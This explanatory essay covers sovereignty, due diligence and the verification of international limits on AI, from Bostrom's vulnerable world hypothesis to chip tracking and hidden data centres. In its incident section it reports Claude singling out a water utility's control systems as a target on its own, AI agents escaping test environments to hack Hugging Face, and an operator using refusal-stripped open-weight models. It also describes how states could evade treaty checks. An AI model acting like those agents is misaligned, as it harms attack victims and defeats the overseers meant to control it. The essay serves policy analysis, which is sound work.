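# Sovereignty and global limits on AI use: how far they can reach without global surveillance

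## Sovereignty, limits on AI use, and what counts as surveillance

Every state claims the right to decide how people on its territory use artificial intelligence (AI), yet harmful uses can hurt people elsewhere. Lawyers, engineers and diplomats therefore argue over which limits on AI use could be enforced across borders and how much monitoring that would require. In this debate, a limit on use is a rule about what people may do with a finished AI model, such as a ban on using one to design a biological weapon.

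Suppose someone runs an AI model on machines in a private flat and uses it to shut down a neighbouring country's hospitals. The neighbouring government traces the attack to a city abroad and asks the authorities there to investigate, but they decline. No foreign police force or international agency may then enter the flat, examine the machines or check what else is running in the country where the flat is without its government's consent.

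Parts of this have already happened. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, traced a hacking campaign to a lone operator in Taiwan. The operator used twelve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. Some of the break-ins succeeded, and the operator took medical data. In Mexico, an unidentified attacker used models from two US companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a campaign against government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the security firm Dragos on the intrusion at a municipal water utility, found that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and identified the utility's control systems as a valuable target on its own. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported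 that the campaign hit nine agencies and that the attempt on the control systems failed.

Neither episode was a catastrophic use, which here means a use of AI that could cause mass death or comparable damage across borders. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, notes that the risk teams of the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

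### What sovereignty means in law

The standard definition of sovereignty comes from the *Island of Palmas case* (1928, Reports of International Arbitral Awards), a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over a small island. Max Huber, the sole arbitrator, wrote that sovereignty between states means independence. Independence over a territory is the right to exercise there, "to the exclusion of any other State, the functions of a State". Those functions include searching premises, seizing computers and compelling a company to open its records. A government may pass laws about conduct abroad, but it may not send its officers abroad to enforce them without the other state's consent. A related rule, non-intervention, forbids it to coerce another state over matters which that state is free to decide for itself.

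A government can still influence foreign companies through its own market. The European Union has been considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the possible fines at up to 3% of yearly sales. Such fines give the EU leverage over a firm that wants European customers, but they don't give European officials the right to search an office in San Francisco, and they provide no leverage over an operator who sells nothing in Europe.

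A state can use its sovereignty to consent to binding limits, and it is no less a state for doing so. The two governments in Huber's case did this in a 1925 agreement that set out how they would choose an arbitrator, what he would decide and when, and committed them to accept his award without appeal. Similarly, a government that signs a treaty admitting inspectors to data centres is exercising authority over its territory, even though it will later have to give them access it would rather refuse. No AI treaty yet provides for such inspectors.

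Politicians often use "sovereignty" in a different sense. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define "AI sovereignty" as a range of strategies by which a country tries to make its own decisions about the AI infrastructure it depends on. India's government has declared that it must have its own sovereign AI, and a French government commission warned in 2024 that France's lag in AI undermined its sovereignty. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, cite both and distinguish two aims that such statements conflate. States want authority over AI infrastructure, and they also want to become more capable through it, which usually means working with the private companies that own it.

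A country may have undisputed legal authority over its data centres and still need foreign chips to fill them. Tanner and colleagues conclude that full independence is out of reach for almost any country, since minerals, chips, networks and models all pass through a few choke points. Whoever controls those supplies has an influence over AI abroad that no right of entry provides. Dependence on foreign supplies also gives governments a reason for suspicion. Tanner and colleagues list protecting national systems from foreign surveillance and disruption as one motive for AI sovereignty, and a government with that worry may see a foreign inspector as another such threat.

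### The duty not to let one's territory harm others

Sovereignty also brings obligations. In the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had struck British warships. The court stated the general rule that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Lawyers call the care this rule requires *due diligence*, and the idea behind it the no-harm principle.

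The principle is best established in environmental law. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Institut de Droit International (2023) quotes, the same court called the duty to respect other states' environment "part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". But McIntyre, in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, points out that compliance depends on how a state behaved, not on whether harm occurred, and that the required conduct can be uncertain in practice. Hazardous activities that no rule forbids, which might include running dangerous models in a data centre, raised a further difficulty. According to a United Nations note, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, took up the subject in 1978 and finished only in 2006, with draft articles and draft principles.

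States disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them online. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, an online legal reference, names twelve states that regard it as binding, including France, Germany, Japan and Australia. It lists Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand among those that have described it as a voluntary norm. The UK government argues that because states have called the norm non-binding, their practice cannot yet have created a specific rule of customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The Toolkit agrees with the states that treat the duty as binding. China has said that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for online activities that undermine national security or interests, a wording that emphasizes other states' security rather than their rights.

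Governments that accept the duty keep it modest:

- The African Union holds that it arises only when a state knows that a wrongful act is coming from its territory, and that control over the territory does not prove such knowledge.
- Austria also counts what a state should have known, and expects each state to keep up a minimum of technical capacity.
- Canada, which speaks of an expectation and not an obligation, would probably excuse a state with limited means that failed to detect an attack.
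- Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic each add that due diligence does not oblige a state to monitor everything on its networks.

In the case of the flat, the host government has broken no rule as long as it had no reason to know what was going on inside. If the injured state sends it evidence and it refuses to investigate, it breaches the duty. Austria gives almost the same example, in which a criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files. After such a refusal, the injured state has a legal grievance and, in Denmark's view, may have a right to countermeasures (acts of retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful), but it still has no right to enter the flat.

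Under this rule, a government that looks less closely learns less and so has fewer duties. Austria's "should have known" standard reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. A duty that begins with knowledge may be enough for a ransomware attack, which victims can report while it is under way, but it may begin too late for an engineered pathogen. Cyber Law Toolkit quotes Austria's view that the standard of care can change with new technology or a new assessment of risk, and *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) already sets out due diligence obligations for AI. Under present law, the no-harm principle gives states a reason to accept limits on AI but no means of checking compliance.

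### Building, releasing and using a model

The stage at which a limit applies determines what there is to check. Developers create a large AI model through a long, expensive computation called *training*. They feed text and other data through thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Over weeks or months, the process adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running it, whether to answer a question or to carry out a task, is called *inference*, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training. Engineers call this computing power *compute* and count it in operations, or FLOP.

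People can reach a closed model only through its developer's own interface, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy. The developer is therefore also a *provider* (a company that runs models for customers or rents out the chips to run them) and can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download the model, alter it and run it unobserved.

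A limit on building might forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A limit on release might forbid a developer to publish the weights of a model that has shown skill with dangerous viruses. A limit on use forbids certain things that people do with a model. The number of people to watch grows with each kind of limit, from a handful of developers with huge computing sites to anybody with a capable computer. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on the development and deployment of the most advanced models. That claim is about developers and doesn't cover someone who already has a copy of the weights at home.

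The Taiwanese operator used both kinds of model. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused the hacking itself, and several returned requests for proof that the work was legal. The commercial versions of Chinese open-source models also refused. The operator then turned to "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their tendency to refuse, and ran them locally. CTC Sentinel reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism found almost no safeguards on such models in a pilot test. The providers' limit on use therefore held only on their own machines. It still hindered the operator, as Acronis found the local models less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. This is one case, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the operator's disadvantage will last only as long as freely available models stay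 well behind closed ones.

Some incidents do not fit these stages neatly. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from their developers' test environments, so the harm came before any customer had misused anything. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI law applies in these cases. A treaty that covered only release and use would not cover them.

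### What a monitor could observe

*Verification* means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it, which always requires observing something. This can be anything from the trade in hardware to people's private lives. Arms control treaties already rely on the less intrusive kinds of observation.

| Rung | What a monitor learns | What stays hidden | Counterpart in arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
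| 1. Chip sales | Who bought AI chips, and how many | Resale, smuggling and what the buyer does | Export licences for nuclear equipment |
| 2. Location and power of data centres | Where large sites stand and how much electricity they draw | What the chips are computing | Satellite images of missile bases; lists of declared nuclear sites |
| 3. Type of workload | Whether chips are training a model or running one, and on what scale | Who ordered the job, and why | Checks that a plant enriches uranium only to the declared level |
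| 4. Customer identity | Who rents the chips or holds the account | What the customer asks for | End-user certificates for certain chemical exports |
| 5. Content of requests | What people ask a model and what it answers | Plans that nobody types; models on unmonitored machines | None |
| 6. Lives offline | Purchases, movements, meetings and conversations | Very little | None |

*Facility monitoring* is the observation of chips, power and workloads at large computing sites, without reading what users write. A *workload* is the job a chip is running, and a declared workload is one that its operator has reported. An inspector on the third rung checks that report against the machine. Nuclear and chemical inspectors do something similar when they compare a plant's records with its tanks and pipes. They may be highly intrusive inside the plant, but they do not read the letters of people outside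 it.

The fifth rung is *content monitoring*, in which people or software examine requests and answers. A *global surveillance system* requires content monitoring but also needs scale and coordination. From here on, it means content monitoring of most people's computing, everywhere, under one authority or several linked ones. A provider that scans its own customers' requests for signs of bomb-making falls well short of that. If every large provider had to do the same, pass its findings to a common agency and extend the scan to privately owned computers, the result would be a global surveillance system. Automated monitoring counts too, because the software reads everyone's requests even if it alerts an official to only a few.

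Monitoring below this line can still be harmful. The European Union once required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who had communicated with whom, but not the content, for between six months and two years. Its highest court struck the law down in 2014 for violating the rights to privacy and data protection. That law was roughly at the fourth rung. The line also may not hold under pressure. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major terrorist attack with AI's help would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including mandated data collection and surveillance.

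Less intrusive forms of monitoring work fairly well for limits on building AI, because training a large model takes many chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. They work badly for limits on use, because a chip helping a student with virology may look the same from outside as one helping a poisoner. The difference is in the content, which a provider can see if it runs the model. If the model runs in a private flat, no outsider can see the content without monitoring the flat.

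### Five positions

People disagree about whether and how to enforce global limits on AI use. Some think only total surveillance could enforce them, because one undetected user might cause a catastrophe. Others think the most dangerous uses need so much compute that monitoring large data centres is enough. A more cautious group would rely on national law and on AI companies, which can already see what their customers ask and refuse to serve them. Defenders of strict sovereignty reject any outside oversight of a country's AI. Others would fund defences instead of limiting use, including vaccines, early warning and secure networks, so that an attack does little damage wherever it starts.

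## The view that only total surveillance could enforce limits on use

If one person running an open-weight model at home could cause a catastrophe, enforcing a limit on use seems to require watching everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest argument for a conclusion of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which predates today's AI models and covers technology in general. The paper discusses AI mainly as a tool for surveillance and as something that rivals might race to build.

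### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it, and it can't be put back once drawn. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

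Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban research in nuclear physics, but staff would leak the secret or foreign scientists would rediscover it. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but some people would hide a supply. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would soon be destroying cities.

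The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
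- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. A few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a drop of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. A catastrophic use of AI could kill millions and still fall far short of that, so his argument doesn't automatically justify the same measures against it. He does count smaller attacks if the technology is so easy to use that hundreds would follow.

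He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring devastation about, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes", the bomb made of glass and metal | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance to bring in states that refuse |
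| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a destructive technology | "Safe first strike", a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance, including inspections |
| 2b | Very many actors each do a little damage, and it adds up | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, if no less cautious actor follows |

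Whether a technology belongs to Type 1 depends on both its power and its ease of use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. People worry about AI help with biological weapons because it might lower the skill required for an attack whose damage has no natural limit.

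Surveillance of the whole population is central only to Type 1. Bostrom finds each alternative inadequate as a general solution. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Secrecy fails once others rediscover the idea, and control of materials fails if the materials are in every home. That leaves policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack.

Policing only some countries would not protect them from a pathogen released in an unpoliced one. Bostrom considers a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. In a Type 1 world, he writes, such a state would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. Under present law, the same state would be making an ordinary sovereign choice. His argument therefore requires an actor able to override sovereignty,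 and he notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do this as well as a world institution could.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound all day, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

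Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

In the paper, Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously watched for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that at that price the system would plausibly pay for itself through ordinary crime prevention. He doesn't estimate what the tags, stations and officers would actually cost.

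The panopticon goes beyond a global surveillance system because it also records life offline. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people type and what their screens show. But a camera around the owner's neck would miss an AI program running unattended in the next room, which needs no typing and may display nothing. To detect it, software on the machine would have to report what the model was doing.

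Bostrom doesn't recommend building any of this. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He lists some of those reasons, including the help such powers would give despots, but doesn't judge which side is stronger. He suggests starting with partial measures in biotechnology, such as tracking key equipment, checking who buys supplies and vetting the staff of certain laboratories. He warns that these would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

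Bostrom also argues that a system like the panopticon would take many years to build, while the warning before an attack might last only days or hours. He therefore raises the possibility of building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", and considers whether requiring several independent parties to approve each use could reduce the risk.

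Readers have often had trouble telling the scenario from a proposal. In an online discussion of the draft, also titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, one reader urged Bostrom to reconsider the panopticon passage before publication, expecting others to report it as a policy recommendation. A later critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, described the scenario as a plan. When a commenter objected, the essay's author admitted that some of the language was sloppy and agreed that the case was only *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

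### Why the number of capable people matters

The argument rests on a piece of probability that Bostrom puts in a footnote. If many actors each have some independent chance of doing a thing, the chance that somebody does it approaches certainty as their number grows. A short formula shows what follows for policing. Let N be the number of actors able to cause a disaster, p the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and d the share of attempts that the authorities stop. Then:

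expected disasters a year = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose 20 actors have the capability and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in any year. That gives 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 attempts a year, or one every fifty years on average. If the authorities stop half of them, there would be an average of one disaster a century.

Now suppose that 10 million people have the capability and that each is a thousand times less likely to try, at 1 in a million a year. Together they would make ten attempts a year. If the authorities stopped half, there would still be five disasters a year. To get back to 0.01 disasters a year, they would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

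| Capable actors (N) | Yearly chance that each tries (p) | Attempts a year | Share to stop for one disaster a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | None |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 99% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 99.9% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured p. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which is optimistic. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give other people the idea.

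Policing raises d, but a government can also lower p through deterrence and lower N by controlling materials or tools. If a control kept the capability from all but 10,000 of the 10 million people, the rate would fall to one disaster a century without any interceptions. One of the partial measures Bostrom mentions would lower N in this way. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine.

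Bostrom is pessimistic about lowering p. Halving p in the formula halves the expected number of disasters, but he calculates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10%. The results differ because he is asking whether civilization survives rather than how many attacks occur. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to destroy civilization. If that number is equally likely to lie anywhere across four powers of ten, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of one power, or 7.5% of the range. Halving the number of would-be attackers saves civilization only if the threshold lies in that band. A rule that aims to prevent individual catastrophes, however, would get the full benefit of halving p.

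### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics, such as the economist Robin Hanson, doubt that destruction is getting easier. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series supporting the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes, hacking or other means. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they start from very unlikely extremes.

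It is fair for Hanson to demand data from anyone who claims a steady trend. This demand does less damage to Bostrom's argument, because his black ball could be a sudden jump that earlier data wouldn't predict. Since Hanson wrote, the Taiwanese operator's campaign has provided some evidence on hacking, but a single case can't establish a trend.

A second reply is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, as *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay first published in its author's newsletter, points out. This is surely true, but under the formula, with 10 million capable actors and no policing, p would have to be 1 in a billion to keep disasters to one a century. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. He offers no survey for that figure, though he does cite two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and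 Al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons. The reply is much stronger if few people are capable of causing a catastrophe.

The same essay questions the assumption that technology will keep advancing. The hypothesis is conditional on that advance, and Bostrom accepts that societies could give up particular lines of research. He rejects only a general halt, which he thinks would be a catastrophe. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, takes the hypothesis seriously and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. If such a map were reliable, governments could restrict a few areas and leave everyone else alone. A blind draw from an urn allows no such selection, but Bostrom concedes that this image is too simple here, since people often have some idea of what they are about to invent.

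According to Bostrom, whether total surveillance would work depends on three things: how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether watchers can tell them apart from permitted behaviour. When an attack uses AI, the preparations are hard to see and hard to distinguish from legitimate work. An agent that probes a network for weaknesses may be working for the network's owner, and even a monitor who reads the whole request has to guess the user's intention.

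There would then be many false alarms. If ten of the 10 million capable people were plotters each year, and the software caught all ten but wrongly flagged only 1 innocent person in 1,000, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter. If the authorities couldn't tell which people were capable and had to watch all eight billion, it would flag eight million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, but even the smaller ratio here is ten times that. His design would reduce wrongful arrests by having officers question people first. But questioning eight million people a year would put officers under pressure to clear them too quickly.

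Stopping 99.9% of attempts is therefore a very demanding standard even for a system that sees everything. The arithmetic that makes total surveillance look necessary also suggests it would be unreliable, so it is a much better argument for measures that keep N small than for total surveillance.

### The same premise as an argument against limits

Some opponents of AI limits agree that enforcement would take total surveillance and treat this as a reason to have no limits. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports an example from a New York Times conference in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

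Hendrycks was proposing a limit on building AI. Under the plan Constantin describes, companies could keep selling inference from their existing models and training narrow ones, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Meanwhile, they would make existing models more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years.

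Bostrom's argument gives Hodak little support here. Bostrom gives a race to build powerful AI as an example of Type 2a, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks. For that type he prescribes global governance and inspection. He is less sure how domestic surveillance could help, and thinks it might make conflict between states worse.

The formula shows that Hodak's objection is partly right and partly wrong. Few organisations can carry out the largest training runs, so N is small, but most of them badly want to, so p is high. If 20 organisations each had an even chance of attempting a forbidden run in a given year, they would make ten attempts on average, as many as the 10 million people in the earlier example. Holding the yearly number of undetected runs to 0.01 would again mean stopping 99.9% of attempts. A pause would therefore need very reliable enforcement, and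 Hodak is right to doubt that this would be easy.

But the inspectors would be watching 20 organisations rather than 10 million people. Large runs also take a long time and use a lot of power, so inspectors would have many chances to notice one. A missed run would lead to disaster only if someone then misused the resulting model or lost control of it. The share of attempts that enforcement must stop depends on N × p, but the number of people who come under surveillance depends mostly on N. Hodak's phrase fits a limit on training much less well than a limit on what individuals do with models they already have.

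People had this argument before the conference, in the comments on the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. One commenter observed that governments had mostly contained nuclear weapons without a "1984-like global government". The comparison works for training to the extent that advanced chips are as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. It doesn't apply to using a model that anyone can download. The essay's author replied with a different objection, that too few countries would join a pause for it to succeed.

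Supporters of slowing down acknowledge that the means of enforcement are missing. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which AI researchers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their admission is a reason against an immediate pause, but it doesn't show that the missing tools would amount to a surveillance state.

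Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. Chips and training methods would keep improving unless the pause also covered research on them, and each improvement would make it cheaper to train a model as capable as the forbidden ones. If a small company or a skilled hobbyist could afford to do so, N would rise from a few dozen towards the millions, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices and homes.

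## The view that watching large data centres is enough

Training a leading AI model currently takes thousands of chips running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Supporters of the second position conclude that governments could enforce the most important limits by supervising large data centres and the trade in chips, without monitoring everybody else's computers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how one state could check another's large-scale use of AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead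 to human extinction. Like the pause Hendrycks called for, their treaty would stop the largest training runs and let people go on using existing models.

### Why chips are easier to watch than people

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. The US company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors they contain, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, and three companies produce the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and, if the tracking failed, halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically feasible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles. China is also building its own supply chain, which would need the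 same supervision.

There are also few large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW). That is roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, the widely used Nvidia chip behind "H100-equivalents", the unit in which researchers measure data centres' size. The estimate probably misses some Chinese and company-owned sites, and it includes many that aren't used for AI. Even so, an inspectorate could manage a list of that length.

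Chips are more practical for supervisors to track than the other things developers need. As Baker and colleagues point out, electricity has many other uses, and an algorithm or a dataset takes up very little space.

### What an inspector would have to establish

Baker and colleagues imagine a "Prover", such as a government that wants to show it is keeping an agreement, and a "Verifier" that checks. The Prover declares which large groups of chips it has and what they have been doing. The Verifier must then establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each task has two parts, which gives four subgoals:

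- The declarations are accurate (1A). A country might report that its chips spent the spring simulating the weather when they were really training a model.
- The declared activity is allowed (1B). A country might describe its new model truthfully and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required safety test.
- The known data centres did nothing else (2A). A site might run the declared job on most of its chips and a forbidden one on the rest.
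- There are no hidden chips (2B). These could be in a secret data centre, in a concealed part of a known one, or in many small places under one owner's control.

If all four hold, no large violation has taken place. But a country that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to defeat, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

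The first two checks can reveal much more than a power meter would. Declarations would cover model weights, training code and usage data, including what users typed and what the model answered. Baker and colleagues propose examining this material on secure computers that both sides have vetted and that release little more than a pass or a fail. Software would still read users' requests, so a rule about deployment could bring in some content monitoring that a rule about training would not need.

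The framework covers only "large-scale" activity, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They write that checking smaller activities could mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four subgoals, so if one failed, the others would still offer some protection.

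1. Security features inside the chips would record what each chip had done.
2. Network taps outside the chips would copy samples of the data passing between them, for comparison with the declared job.
3. Sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use, while separate trusted computers re-ran parts of the declared job.
4. Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations in confidence.
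5. Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies would gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications.

The first three depend on hardware and aren't ready. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could probably circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress, and that as of early 2025 most of the unsolved problems were receiving little or no work.

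Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most verification methods needed years of research. They identified one that could start immediately: inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. More physical access can often make up for missing technology, but that access is a serious drawback for a government worried about foreign spying.

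### Relying on people

The other three layers need no new technology. They depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret, and AI developers employ many people. In technical papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

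The probability argument that made Bostrom pessimistic helps inspectors here. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The 1% is invented, and the chances wouldn't really be independent, since a government could vet and intimidate everyone on a secret project at once. But the comparison shows why these methods suit large projects much better than small ones.

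Whistleblowers first need to know what their employer has told the inspectors. Baker and colleagues would let staff see some of the declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that an employer could not easily silence them. Anonymity and financial rewards would give them more reason to speak. The MIRI draft would also cancel contract terms that forbid such reports and have member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspection system has no comparable protection, so an informant depends on the laws of the country they are informing on.

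Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody intends to report one. An inspector might ask several engineers separately what a group of chips was doing in March. If the declaration was false, the engineers would all need to have learned the same story to hide this. Both sides would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

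National intelligence agencies can work without the cooperation of the state they are watching. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. Scher and colleagues give the example of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, about which member states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents. Countries with weaker intelligence agencies could rely on stronger rivals, such as the United States and China, to watch each other. But outsiders would find it hard to check evidence from secret sources. Intelligence work also involves spying on people, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to watch only buildings and chips.

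Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods would work. A government could use a small, carefully chosen team to carry out a violation, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over engineering work. It would probably still need some managers, builders and maintenance staff.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Investigators could start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that very high figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden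 cluster.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI could match only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. A government could also demand sales records and interview suppliers.

Investigators could also look for physical signs, which weaken quickly as sites get smaller. The last column of this table shows how long each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for training a model. These times come from scaling Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would take two years.

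| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A huge site and power supply | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
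| 16 | 0.026 MW, with cooling | Steady power use equal to about 20 American homes | 2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program, using satellite images, recognised every data centre above about 10 MW and missed every one below that level. They caution that this is a single analysis with only four smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The result also depends on nobody trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

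Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a state could build data centres underground or underwater. Either choice would involve more contractors who might reveal the project.

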